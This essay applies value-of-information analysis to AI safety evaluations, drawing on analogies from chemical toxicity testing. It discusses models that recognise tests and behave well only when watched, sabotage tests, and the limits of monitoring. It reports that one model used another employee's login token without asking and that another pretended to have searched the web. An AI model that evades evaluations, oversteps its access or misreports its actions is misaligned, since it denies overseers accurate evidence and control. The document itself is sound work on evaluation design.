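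Common practice is at the low end of this table. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), tests in the style of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench put each prompt to a model one or three times. This takes little compute and lets testers cover many kinds of risk, but it cannot show how often a model would fail if people asked the same thing repeatedly. These tests also use a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Three attempts then provide little more information than one, and the formula above, which assumes independence, would overstate how informative they are. The paper proposes instead sampling the same prompts many times, with the number of samples set by the precision required.

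The right number of attempts also depends on how often a dangerous model would succeed. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts on its simulated network, and it succeeded in 30% of them. Ten attempts would nearly always expose a model with that success rate, but 60% of the time they would miss a model with a 5% success rate.

Returns do not always diminish from the start. If the probability of danger is 10%, the developer restricts the model by default, and the test is useful only if a run of failed attempts could justify release. That takes at least 16 consecutive failures. A test with 10 attempts is worth nothing, because the model stays restricted even if all 10 fail. A test with 30 attempts is worth 23.5 units, and one with 60 is worth 40.4. A developer who saw that a small test made no difference might wrongly conclude that a larger one wouldn't either.

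Patent searches have the same structure. A single earlier document can show that an invention is not new, and each irrelevant document makes it a little less likely that such a document exists. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) have the searcher continue only while the next document is worth more than the cost of reading it. They say its value can be no more than the EVPI multiplied by the chance that the document is relevant. That limit is too low, as the running example shows. The first attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.2% of the EVPI is 0.08 units, so the developer would conclude that even one attempt was not worth its cost of 0.1. But a success would prevent a loss of 1,000 units, so the attempt is worth 0.2% of 1,000, or 2 units. The EVPI of 40 already allows for the fact that the model is probably safe, and multiplying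 it by the chance of success counts that fact twice. The mistake is smaller when the searcher starts from even odds, as theirs does. In their experiments, the rules still generally did better than existing ones, which aim to find a fixed share of the relevant documents.

### When there is no formula

With two kinds of system and two test results, the whole calculation fits in a small table. Real evaluations can produce scores on many tasks, and the analyst may be unsure about the losses and the quality of the safeguards as well. In such cases the usual method is simulation:

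1. Draw one possible state of the world at random, in proportion to how probable it seems now.
2. Generate the data that the proposed study might produce if that were the truth.
3. Update on the data as if they were real, and choose the action that then looks best.
4. Record how that action would turn out in the state drawn at the beginning.

The EVSI is the average result after many repetitions minus the expected result of deciding now. For the test at the start of this section, the computer would draw a dangerous system 4% of the time, and the EVSI would settle near 27.2.

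Updating is difficult when it needs its own simulation, because the computer then has to run thousands of draws inside each of thousands of imagined studies. One shortcut, moment matching, starts from the calculation for perfect information about whatever the study would measure. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) gives the example of a clinical trial, which would teach researchers about a drug's effect but probably not about what the disease costs society. Learning the effect exactly could move their estimate of the drug's net benefit a long way up or down. A trial of limited size would give a similar distribution of possible estimates, but a narrower one. The method therefore takes the distribution for exact knowledge and shrinks it until its variance matches the variance expected from the planned trial. In the three examples in the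 2021 paper on imperfect implementation, moment matching was 6 to 60 times faster than the full nested simulation.

Doctors use risk prediction models to decide whom to treat, and before trusting a model in a new population, they want to check it on patients from that population. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) calculated how much a check of a given size would be worth for a model that predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack. They had fitted the model to 17,796 patients from outside the United States in a clinical trial, and they supposed that only 500 American patients were available so far, 43 of whom had died.

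The value depended on the predicted risk at which a doctor would treat, which is a break-even probability like the developer's 4.8%. A doctor who treats at a risk of 2% accepts up to 49 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. At that threshold, perfect knowledge of the model's performance was worth 0.00125 correctly identified high-risk patients per decision, after a deduction for unnecessary treatments. A study of 1,000 more patients was worth 0.00101, about four-fifths as much, and going beyond 4,000 patients would have added little.

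These small numbers add up over the United States' roughly 800,000 heart attacks a year, where the study of 1,000 patients would be worth 806 additional correct identifications annually. Fewer than 806 lives would be saved, since treatment does not save everyone. For doctors who treat at 5% or 10%, even perfect information was worth zero, because the 500 patients had already shown that using the model was the best choice and no plausible result would have changed that. Whether the study was worth doing therefore depended on the threshold at which the model's users would treat.

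Sadatsafavi and colleagues did not say how many patients a researcher should recruit, because they measured the benefit in patients, while a study's cost is in money. They also considered only the uncertainty from having a limited sample, not the possibility that the sample doesn't represent the population. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) extended the method to an earlier decision, whether to collect more data for building a model or move on to checking it.

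### Was the rodent test worth its price?

For decades, the standard way to find out whether a chemical might cause cancer in people has been to give it to rats or mice for most of their lives. In 1988 Lester Lave and colleagues examined whether this test was worth doing. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) calls their work a classic example of value of information analysis. Their two-by-two table, much like the one for the 1,000 systems, set whether a chemical causes cancer in humans against whether the rodent test is positive. They compared testing with not testing and concluded that for most chemicals the test was not cost-effective.

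An informative test may still not be worth buying, because its value grows with what is at stake in the decision while its price stays the same. If both losses in the running example were a tenth as large, the developer would make all the same choices, but the EVSI would fall from 27.2 units to 2.7, and a test costing 10 units would no longer be worth buying. The same applies to testing a chemical that few people encounter, since less is at stake.

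For a widely used chemical, the answer may well be different. Taylor, Evans and McKone (1993), in *The Value of Animal Test Information in Environmental Control Decisions*, examined when an animal study justifies its cost, and presented their results so that they could be scaled to different levels of human exposure. They also treated the study as evidence of how potent a carcinogen is, which a table of positives and negatives leaves out. A regulator might need to know the potency to decide how strictly to control a chemical that everyone already agrees is dangerous.

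The price also affects which test to choose. *Screening Toxic Chemicals* (1988) found that the best screening test need be neither the most accurate nor the least expensive. Suppose the developer in the running example has three evaluations to choose from:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | EVSI | Price | EVSI minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 15.2 | 2 | 13.2 |
| 80% | 10% | 27.2 | 10 | 17.2 |
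| 95% | 5% | 35.6 | 25 | 10.6 |

The developer should buy the evaluation with 80% sensitivity. The necessity criterion that Mougan and colleagues describe for AI regulation would not settle this choice. It rules out an evaluation if another is at least as effective and less burdensome, but here the more accurate evaluations have higher prices, so it rules out none of the three. Mougan and colleagues doubt that any single measure could rank evaluations by what they reveal about risk, because evaluations provide different kinds of information. EVSI gives a single number, but only for one decision at a time and for someone willing to state the probabilities and losses.

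Regulators have generally not set their testing requirements this way. *Precision requirements in pesticide risk assessments* (Goeschl and Heyen, 2016) compares the theory with the European Union's rules for approving the active substances in pesticides. Under the theory, the regulator should work out the best approval decision after each possible result, then use those decisions to value a more precise test, so the amount of testing would vary by substance. The EU rules instead required a two-year cancer study in rats for every active substance, and a second study in mice unless the applicant could justify leaving it out. A developer who runs the same evaluations on every new model is taking a similar approach, and will probably test some models too much and others too little.

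## Step three: judge how much the result would really tell

The 80% sensitivity in the running example was an assumption, and for a real AI evaluation it is the hardest number in the calculation to find. A hospital can measure a medical test's sensitivity by running it on patients whose illness other evidence has confirmed, but AI developers have no systems that they know to be dangerous. They can estimate the false-alarm rate by checking whether each flag was real, but a dangerous system that passes looks just like a safe one. Souly and colleagues found the automated grader in their sabotage tests hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on.

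With a 4% probability of danger and a 10% false-alarm rate, a test with sensitivity *s* is worth

EVSI = 40 × *s* − 4.8.

Each percentage point of sensitivity above 12% is therefore worth 0.4 units, and at 12% or less the test is worth nothing. If the true figure is 30% instead of 80%, the test catches only 12 of the 40 dangerous systems in every 1,000, and its value falls from 27.2 units to 7.2. A developer who spent 10 units on it would have spent more than it was worth. If the test misses so much because it is unrealistic, making it more realistic is worth up to 20 units.

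Because there are few dangerous systems to test on, researchers can build some and see whether the test detects them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions an exercise of this kind, in which scores alone did not separate some of the dangerously misaligned test models (models with goals or habits their developers would not want) from models that were merely unreliable, so people also had to review the results. Such exercises give a rough idea of a test's sensitivity, though a model made dangerous on purpose may be easier or harder to detect than one that became dangerous by accident.

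### What a failed task proves

In a capability evaluation, a pass means that the testers could not get the system to do something. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), this shows that the system is safe only if the testers thought of all the relevant ways it could cause harm, used tasks that are good stand-ins for those harms, and drew out the system's full ability.

A task is a good stand-in for a harm only if every system that could cause the harm could also do the task. If there is another route, a dangerous system can fail the task and so pass the evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to rule out other routes for human misuse, if they understood the threats as well as the attackers did. They saw no clear way to do so for a system acting on its own, because it might cause harm by a route that no human would take.

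Elicitation, or drawing out a system's full ability, is also easier to judge for misuse than for a system acting on its own. Testers can use a version of the model that has had no safety training, and can train it further, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If testers fail with these advantages, most misusers probably will too. A system acting on its own has no human user to compare with, so testers have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and they may not know where that limit is.

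Barnett and Thiergart concluded that regulators should make developers state and justify these assumptions, and should be able to halt development when the justifications are inadequate. Value-of-information analysis is less strict, because a doubtful assumption lowers the sensitivity a developer can reasonably claim for a test, but whether to release the system still depends on the earlier evidence and the two losses.

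Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 4.6 show how large the elicitation gap can be. As step one described, experimental software more than doubled the model's score on one research task. In a separate test of sabotage planning, Anthropic found that it had clearly not drawn out the model's full ability. The company had little confidence in the result and no other test of that ability ready.

The survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher had a different weakness. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three of the 16 first answered that this was likely with better tools, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it rated this a minor issue. Following up only with people who gave such answers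 can correct the wrong ones, but it can also reverse right ones, and it can't identify anyone who wrongly answered no.

In 2024 there was already a mathematical model of what weak tests do to estimates of danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and took the highest level that any test had detected as the estimate for the system. Their model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per unit of the scale, the chance that they find nothing between a threshold *T* and the system's true level *y* is

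e^(−*k* × (*y* − *T*)).

In their illustration, the threshold is 5 and the system eventually reaches 10. A detection rate of 0.5 fits their figures. The chance of never noticing that the system has crossed the threshold is then e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If evaluators build few tests for dangers above level 6 and the detection rate there drops to 0.1, the chance of missing the crossing rises to e^(−0.5 − 0.4), or about 41%.

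The numbers are only illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explained that real sensitivities are hard to work out from the results evaluators publish. But the model shows how reusing the same tests can mislead developers. The estimate tracks the danger fairly well until the systems outgrow the tests. It then stops rising, just as it would if the danger had stopped rising.

### When a model recognizes the test

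Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes the most trouble in propensity evaluations. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes the test will pass even if it is dangerous. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because it can tell that nothing there has real consequences. So awareness can both lower an evaluation's sensitivity and raise its false-alarm rate.

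Repeating such a test does not solve the problem. Step two assumed that a dangerous model had an independent 5% chance of being exposed in each attempt, so 60 attempts exposed 95% of dangerous models and were worth 38.2 units. If 60% of dangerous models instead recognize the test and behave well every time, 60 attempts are worth 15.3 units. Even unlimited attempts would be worth only 16, because they could expose at most 40% of dangerous models.

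Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognize tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

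These scores are sensitive to the method. Questions chosen to suit one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models. The scores also depended on which model had produced the ordinary transcripts, because all the judges found those from Claude models less test-like. Since the researchers asked the models directly, they treated the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

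Models that notice a test do not always change their behavior, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. A developer therefore cannot calculate a test's sensitivity just from how often the model recognizes tests. If a model recognizes 90% of them, the sensitivity might be anywhere from very low to almost what it would be if the model recognized none.

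Developers often use an easier measure, the rate at which a model mentions that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates in safety tests and real traffic, except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarks that the user is attempting a jailbreak. A high rate is a useful warning that a test looks contrived, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it looks realistic, as AISI found in three working days of testing an early version of Opus 4.6.

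| AISI's measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from a pair of conversations | 72% | 80% |
| Recognizes a single conversation as an evaluation | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model mentioned testing about a fifth as often as the older one, but was better at recognizing when it was being tested. A developer who tracked only the mentions could have concluded that the tests had become more convincing.

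### The assessment that Apollo Research did not give

Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for misalignment, received early versions of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, 2026. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, Apollo said it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", which it expected to take a significant amount of time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and said its tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

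Apollo in effect judged that the EVSI of its existing tests was close to zero, though it did not put it in these terms. If aligned and misaligned models would both behave well in a test they recognized, good behavior barely changes the odds that the model is dangerous. The developer in the running example would then release the system, just as it would have without the test. Bad behavior might still have been informative, even from a model that recognized the tests, but Apollo evidently thought it too unlikely to rely on.

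Apollo's decision to say nothing, which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes as a notable case, was useful in itself. Apollo had seen no serious misbehavior and could have reported a clean result. Readers who took the preliminary findings for a pass would then have thought the tests were more sensitive than Apollo believed them to be.

Anthropic released the model in February, relying on other evidence. Its staff had used pre-release versions for ordinary work and reported hundreds of observations. An automated monitor had checked about 10% of the model's actions in internal coding work. Anthropic had also rerun 9,000 past coding requests with the new model and found no sabotage. Real work gave the model few signs of a test, and the evidence included some real misbehavior. In one case, the model needed access to a website, found a login token it had identified as another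 employee's, and used it without asking. The monitoring could therefore catch some kinds of misconduct, but ordinary coding offers few opportunities for the rare and serious kinds.

Anthropic also ran about 2,400 simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior, then tried to measure how much evaluation awareness had affected the results. Researchers found four patterns in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, weakened them, and ran the tests again. Weakening one of the patterns moderately increased misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but the rate was still below that of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misbehavior stayed near zero whichever pattern the researchers weakened.

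This is some of the best evidence available on whether the good results were only a response to being tested, but it has gaps. Anthropic still found frequent internal signs of awareness of being tested during the blackmail test after the intervention, so the experiment did not show how a fully unsuspecting model would behave. The increase in misuse is also hard to interpret. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots malicious requests. If so, it would also be suspicious of malicious users in real life, and weakening that suspicion would make it look worse than it is.

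Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was not preventing it from learning about important problems. METR was less sure. It agreed with the overall risk estimate in Anthropic's sabotage report but disagreed mainly about the "sensitivity of the alignment assessment". METR expected models to recognize artificial scenarios, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

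### Making tests harder to recognize

A model can recognize a test by its setting or by what it is asked to do, and AISI has made much more progress in making the setting realistic than the tasks. Souly and colleagues made their simulated AI company more convincing by copying the tools and message formats of a real coding assistant. To test the setting alone, they ran tasks from AISI's own use of that assistant in the simulation, then asked models to tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

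Their sabotage tests used the same simulation, but models could still tell the tests apart from ordinary use. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* attributes this to the tasks. Few real users ask a coding assistant to help make a future model less inclined to preserve itself, so the request looks suspicious however realistic the setting. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not always matter, because the model would also be suspicious if the same task came up in real use, so its behavior in the test would still be a fair guide. That argument works only if real opportunities for sabotage look like the ones in the test.

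In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's approach, which uses real conversations instead of invented tasks. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. The rate for the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic.

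OpenAI later released the models, so the researchers could check their forecasts against what happened, which is rare in AI evaluation. The comparison showed that some test results do carry over to real use. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehavior had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those kinds of misbehavior, the older method was right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

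On average, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates had changed substantially. Those cases matter most to a developer, who needs no new test to predict that rates will stay the same. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, which better engineering might remove.

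Agents are harder to simulate because a model that edits files and runs programs needs a believable response to each action. OpenAI had another model imitate those responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding work. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the imitating model the original code, past responses and read-only access to network services, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

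A realistic test can still have very low sensitivity to rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one such failure, however natural the conversations are. The same simulation would almost certainly detect a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Because a test's sensitivity varies with the danger, a developer has to estimate it for the particular danger that might change the decision.

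### The cost of overrating a test

A developer that underrates a test may skip it when it was worth running, but overrating a test can be worse, because the developer may then release a system it should have restricted.

Suppose the probability of danger is 10%. Without a test, the developer restricts the system, for an expected loss of 45 units. The developer then runs an evaluation that it believes has 80% sensitivity, and the system passes. If that belief were right, the probability of danger would fall to 2.4%, below the break-even probability of 4.8%, and the developer should release the system. But if the sensitivity is really 30%, the probability falls only to 8%, and the developer should still restrict the system.

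Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 30 of the dangerous ones and misses 70, which the developer releases at a loss of 70,000 units. It also flags 90 safe systems, and restricting them loses another 4,500 units. The total loss is 74,500 units, or 74.5 per system. Without the test, the developer would have lost 45 units per system, so running the test and believing it raises the expected loss by 29.5 units per system, even if the test is free. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the decision-maker interprets the evidence correctly.

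| Actual sensitivity | Probability of danger after a pass | Expected loss if every pass leads to release | Change from restricting without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.0% | 74.5 | +29.5 |
| 55% | 5.3% | 49.5 | +4.5 |
| 60% | 4.7% | 44.5 | −0.5 |
| 80% | 2.4% | 24.5 | −20.5 |

A pass justifies release only if the sensitivity is at least 59.5%. The same overestimate of sensitivity does less damage when the probability of danger is 4%. In that case, the developer should restrict the system after a flag and release it after a pass whether the sensitivity is 30% or 80%. The mistake doesn't change that decision, although the developer may have paid too much for the test.

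A developer who is unsure of the test's sensitivity can average the possible values. If 30% and 80% seem equally likely, the test flags a dangerous system 55% of the time on average. When the probability of danger is 10%, a 55% detection rate is too low for a pass to justify release. The test is then worth nothing, because the developer should restrict the system whatever the result.

It may still be worth finding out how good the test is, for example by trying it on models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. The test's sensitivity is equally likely to be 80%, which would make the test worth 20.5 units, or 30%, which would leave it worthless. Learning the sensitivity is therefore worth up to 10.25 units, even though it gives no direct information about the system awaiting release.

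## Step four: subtract the cost of the work and of the wait

The test in the running example is worth 27.2 units only if the result arrives immediately and the work costs nothing. Real evaluations take staff, computing power and time, so the figure that matters for the decision is

net value = EVSI − cost of delay − cost of the work.

The cost of delay is the value lost because the finding arrives later. It is easy to overlook because the developer gets no bill for it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this calculation for chemical testing, the cost of delay was tens of thousands of times the price of the tests.

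### Six months or eight years

Fewer than a quarter of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce have traditional data on their toxicity to people, according to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*. ETAP is a new, quick assessment meant to fill that gap. EPA compared it with the traditional assessment, which starts with a two-year rodent study. Both estimate how much of a chemical a person can safely swallow each day.

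EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), a draft for outside reviewers, gives the times and costs. The rodent study takes four years and costs $4 million, and the formal assessment of its results takes four more years. For the quick assessment, scientists give rats the chemical for five days and measure changes in gene activity in 12 tissues. The whole assessment takes about six months and costs $200,000.

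The quick assessment is less precise than the slow one. Before any testing, one standard deviation of uncertainty about a chemical's toxicity is a factor of about 8 in either direction. The quick assessment reduces that to a factor of 2.5, and the slow one to about 2.1.

EPA then calculated what each result would be worth, using the framework that Hagiwara and colleagues had published. Hagiwara's *Case Study Results* presents the central scenario, with moderate exposure to the chemical. The regulator here is a "benefit-risk decision-maker", who chooses the reduction in exposure with the lowest expected total of harm to health and cost of the reduction.

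| | Quick assessment | Slow assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the result | 6 months | 8 years |
| Value if the result came immediately | $133 billion | $143 billion |
| Cost of delay | $12 billion | $169 billion |
| Price of the testing | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Net value | $121 billion | −$26 billion |

Knowing the chemical's toxicity exactly and immediately would be worth $154 billion, and either assessment would provide most of that value if it were instant. Without delays, the slower assessment would be worth $10 billion more than the faster one, but its delay reduces its value by $157 billion more. The prices of the assessments are too small to affect the rounded totals.

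The slow assessment's net value is negative because it delays action for eight years. On current knowledge, the best action would be to cut exposure by 78%, but EPA assumed that the regulator cannot act while waiting for the result, so people go on taking in the chemical at the old rate. The more accurate decision at the end doesn't make up for losing eight years of that cut. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because waiting removes the option of acting now.

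### What the EPA result depends on

The sums are so large because EPA assumed that the chemical reaches all 330 million people in the United States. Each case of illness costs $10,000 a year, and eliminating exposure would cost $23.1 billion a year. A new regulation takes effect two years after the regulator decides on it. The calculation covers 20 years and discounts future costs and benefits by 5% a year.

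The slow assessment is worse than useless only because the regulator is assumed to do nothing in the meantime. If the regulator could impose the 78% cut immediately and revise it when the result came in, the wait would only postpone improvements on that cut. EPA's figures for another kind of regulator, who takes no action without a test result, suggest how much value is lost through postponement alone. For that regulator, the slow assessment was worth $135 billion, or 43% of the $314 billion that an immediate result would have been worth. The same share of $143 billion is about $61 billion, so the slow assessment would be worth having, though it would be worth only about half as much as the quick one.

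EPA also varied the other assumptions. Paoli (2023), in *Value of Information Case Study*, counted 153 scenarios for the benefit-risk regulator, and the quick assessment had a higher net value than the slow one in all of them. The slow assessment had a negative net value in 73 scenarios. In 29 scenarios, both assessments had a negative net value, so the regulator should have acted immediately without any new test.

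Those 29 were the scenarios in which the argument for eliminating exposure was already overwhelming, because exposure was high, the illness was serious or control was cheap. If each case of illness costs $110,000 a year, EPA's figure for a fatal illness, the quick assessment has a net value of −$48 billion and the slow one −$2 trillion. If each case costs only $1,000, both are worthwhile, with net values of $12 billion and $6 billion. The slow assessment also becomes worthwhile, with a net value of $23 billion, if the chemical reaches only half the population.

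The ranking of the two assessments does change for the regulator who takes no action without a test result. This "target-risk decision-maker" ignores the cost of control and regulates only when the risk is at least 95% likely to exceed a set target. Of this regulator's 153 scenarios, the quick assessment was better in 127, the slow one was better in 13, and neither was necessary in the other 13. Where the slow assessment was better, the average risk was low, so waiting did little harm, and the quick assessment was often too imprecise to give the regulator the required confidence. With the lowest exposure, for example, the slow assessment was worth $15 million and the quick one $9 million. The slow assessment was better more often when EPA assumed that the quick test's disagreement with traditional studies was an additional source of error.

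The outside panel that reviewed the draft approved of the method but had reservations about the inputs (EPA Board of Scientific Counselors, *Responses to Charge Questions*, 2023). It asked the agency to try shorter versions of the traditional process, such as six years instead of eight, or a 90-day animal study. It noted that few chemicals have no relevant data, and that the quick assessment doesn't identify which illness a chemical causes. It also warned against using the result to justify abandoning traditional assessments in other settings. In the final version, *EPA Value of Information Report* (2024), Devito, Harrill and colleagues still concluded that a faster assessment has large benefits.

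How much accuracy matters also depends on how fine a distinction the decision requires. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) compared five hypothetical toxicity tests by their cost per correct decision. Cutting a test's cost or duration fivefold could do more to make it the best choice than cutting its uncertainty fivefold. But when the regulator had to choose among several actions based on small differences in risk, uncertainty mattered about as much as time and cost. By the same reasoning, a quick test is often enough for an AI developer choosing between release and restriction, but a developer choosing among several levels of safeguards may need a more accurate test.

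### A six-week hold

A chemical stays in use while EPA assesses it, so waiting prolongs the harm if the chemical is dangerous. An AI developer who withholds a system from the public during evaluation instead delays its benefits if the system is safe.

Suppose the system in the running example has a useful life of 25 weeks, after which a successor replaces it, and that harm and benefit accrue evenly over that time. The test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate takes six weeks, and the developer holds the system until the result arrives. For those six weeks the hold has the same effect as restriction, which would lose 48 units over the full 25 weeks at a 4% probability of danger. For the other 19 weeks the developer acts on the result, which would lose 12.8 units over the full 25. The expected loss is therefore

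48 × 6/25 + 12.8 × 19/25 = 11.5 + 9.7 = 21.2 units.

Releasing the system immediately would lose 40 units, so the test is worth 18.8 units before the cost of the work, compared with 27.2 if the result were instant. The cost of delay is the difference, 8.4 units. Of this, 6.5 units are lost because the result guides only 19 of the 25 weeks. The other 1.9 are lost because holding the system is a slightly worse way to spend the first six weeks than releasing it. (A developer who could reliably withdraw the system might release it and test it at the same time, an option that step five examines.)

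Each week of the hold loses (48 − 12.8) / 25, or about 1.4 units, so the test is worth nothing once it takes 19.3 weeks.

At a 10% probability of danger, restriction is already the default, so holding the system during the test adds no loss. The wait only delays the release of a safe system that passes. This delay reduces the test's value from 20.5 units to 19/25 of that, or 15.6. Before subtracting the cost of the work, the value cannot fall below zero, however long the test takes.

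| Length of the hold | Value at a 4% probability of danger | Value at a 10% probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 20.5 |
| 1 week | 25.8 | 19.7 |
| 6 weeks | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| 12 weeks | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| 19 weeks | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| 25 weeks | −8.0 | 0 |

For short holds, the test is worth more at 4%, as it was when the result was instant. By 12 weeks, the order has reversed. A slow evaluation is therefore better suited to a system the developer is inclined to restrict than to one it is inclined to release.

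The hold also narrows the range of probabilities in which the test is worth doing. If the work costs 10 units, a six-week hold shrinks the range from 1.9–14.3% to 3.0–13.0%. Below that range, a hold can do harm even if the test is free. At a probability of 1%, an instant result would be worth 3.1 units, but waiting six weeks for it leaves the developer 7.2 units worse off than releasing the system immediately. Both this loss and EPA's −$26 billion arise because waiting for useful evidence prevents a better action.

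Delay can also change which evaluation to choose. Step two compared three and recommended the middle one. Suppose the most basic takes one week, the middle one six weeks and the most thorough twelve.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Hold | EVSI | Value after the delay | Price | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1 week | 15.2 | 14.3 | 2 | 12.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 6 weeks | 27.2 | 18.8 | 10 | 8.8 |
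| 95% | 5% | 12 weeks | 35.6 | 14.7 | 25 | −10.3 |

The developer should now choose the one-week test, even though it misses half of dangerous systems. The most thorough test was worth buying when only its price counted, but counting the wait makes it worse than no test. This result depends on the 4% probability of danger. At 10%, a pass on the one-week test would still leave the probability of danger at 5.8%, above break-even, so that test would be worth nothing.

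The 25 weeks matter as much as the length of the test. If a successor replaces the system after 12 weeks and the total losses stay the same, a six-week hold uses up half the system's life, and the test is worth 9.6 units instead of 18.8. The calculation assumes that the successor arrives on the same date whether or not the developer holds this system. If the hold takes staff away from the successor and delays it, the developer has to count that loss too.

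### What AI evaluations cost

Automated tests are cheap for a large developer. The project described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) spent about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt, to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) through 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent through eight of that leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in model usage fees.

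A single benchmark can cost more than that. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and that the most expensive model cost over $2,200 on a version that includes images. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The same article mentions that costs for identical tasks varied 33-fold, mostly because the software around the model differed.

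These benchmarks mainly measure ordinary skills, but tests for dangerous capabilities run agents in much the same way. Most of the leaderboard's benchmarks record only one attempt per task. Repeating the $800 set 59 times, the best number of attempts in step two, would cost about $47,000, which is a lot for a university group but not for a company deciding whether to release a major model.

To compare these prices with the cost of waiting, suppose that one unit is worth $1 million, so restricting a safe system forgoes $50 million of benefit over its life. The $47,000 is then about 0.05 units, while each week of the hold loses 1.4 units, or $1.4 million, at a 4% probability of danger. A developer should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.4 million to get the same result a week sooner, by buying more computing power or hiring more testers. At a 10% probability, a week is worth about $0.8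 million. For a system with more users, waiting would cost more, but running the tests would cost the same.

Tests that need rare materials are an exception. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that the company would have to buy information about these vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as a week of the hold.

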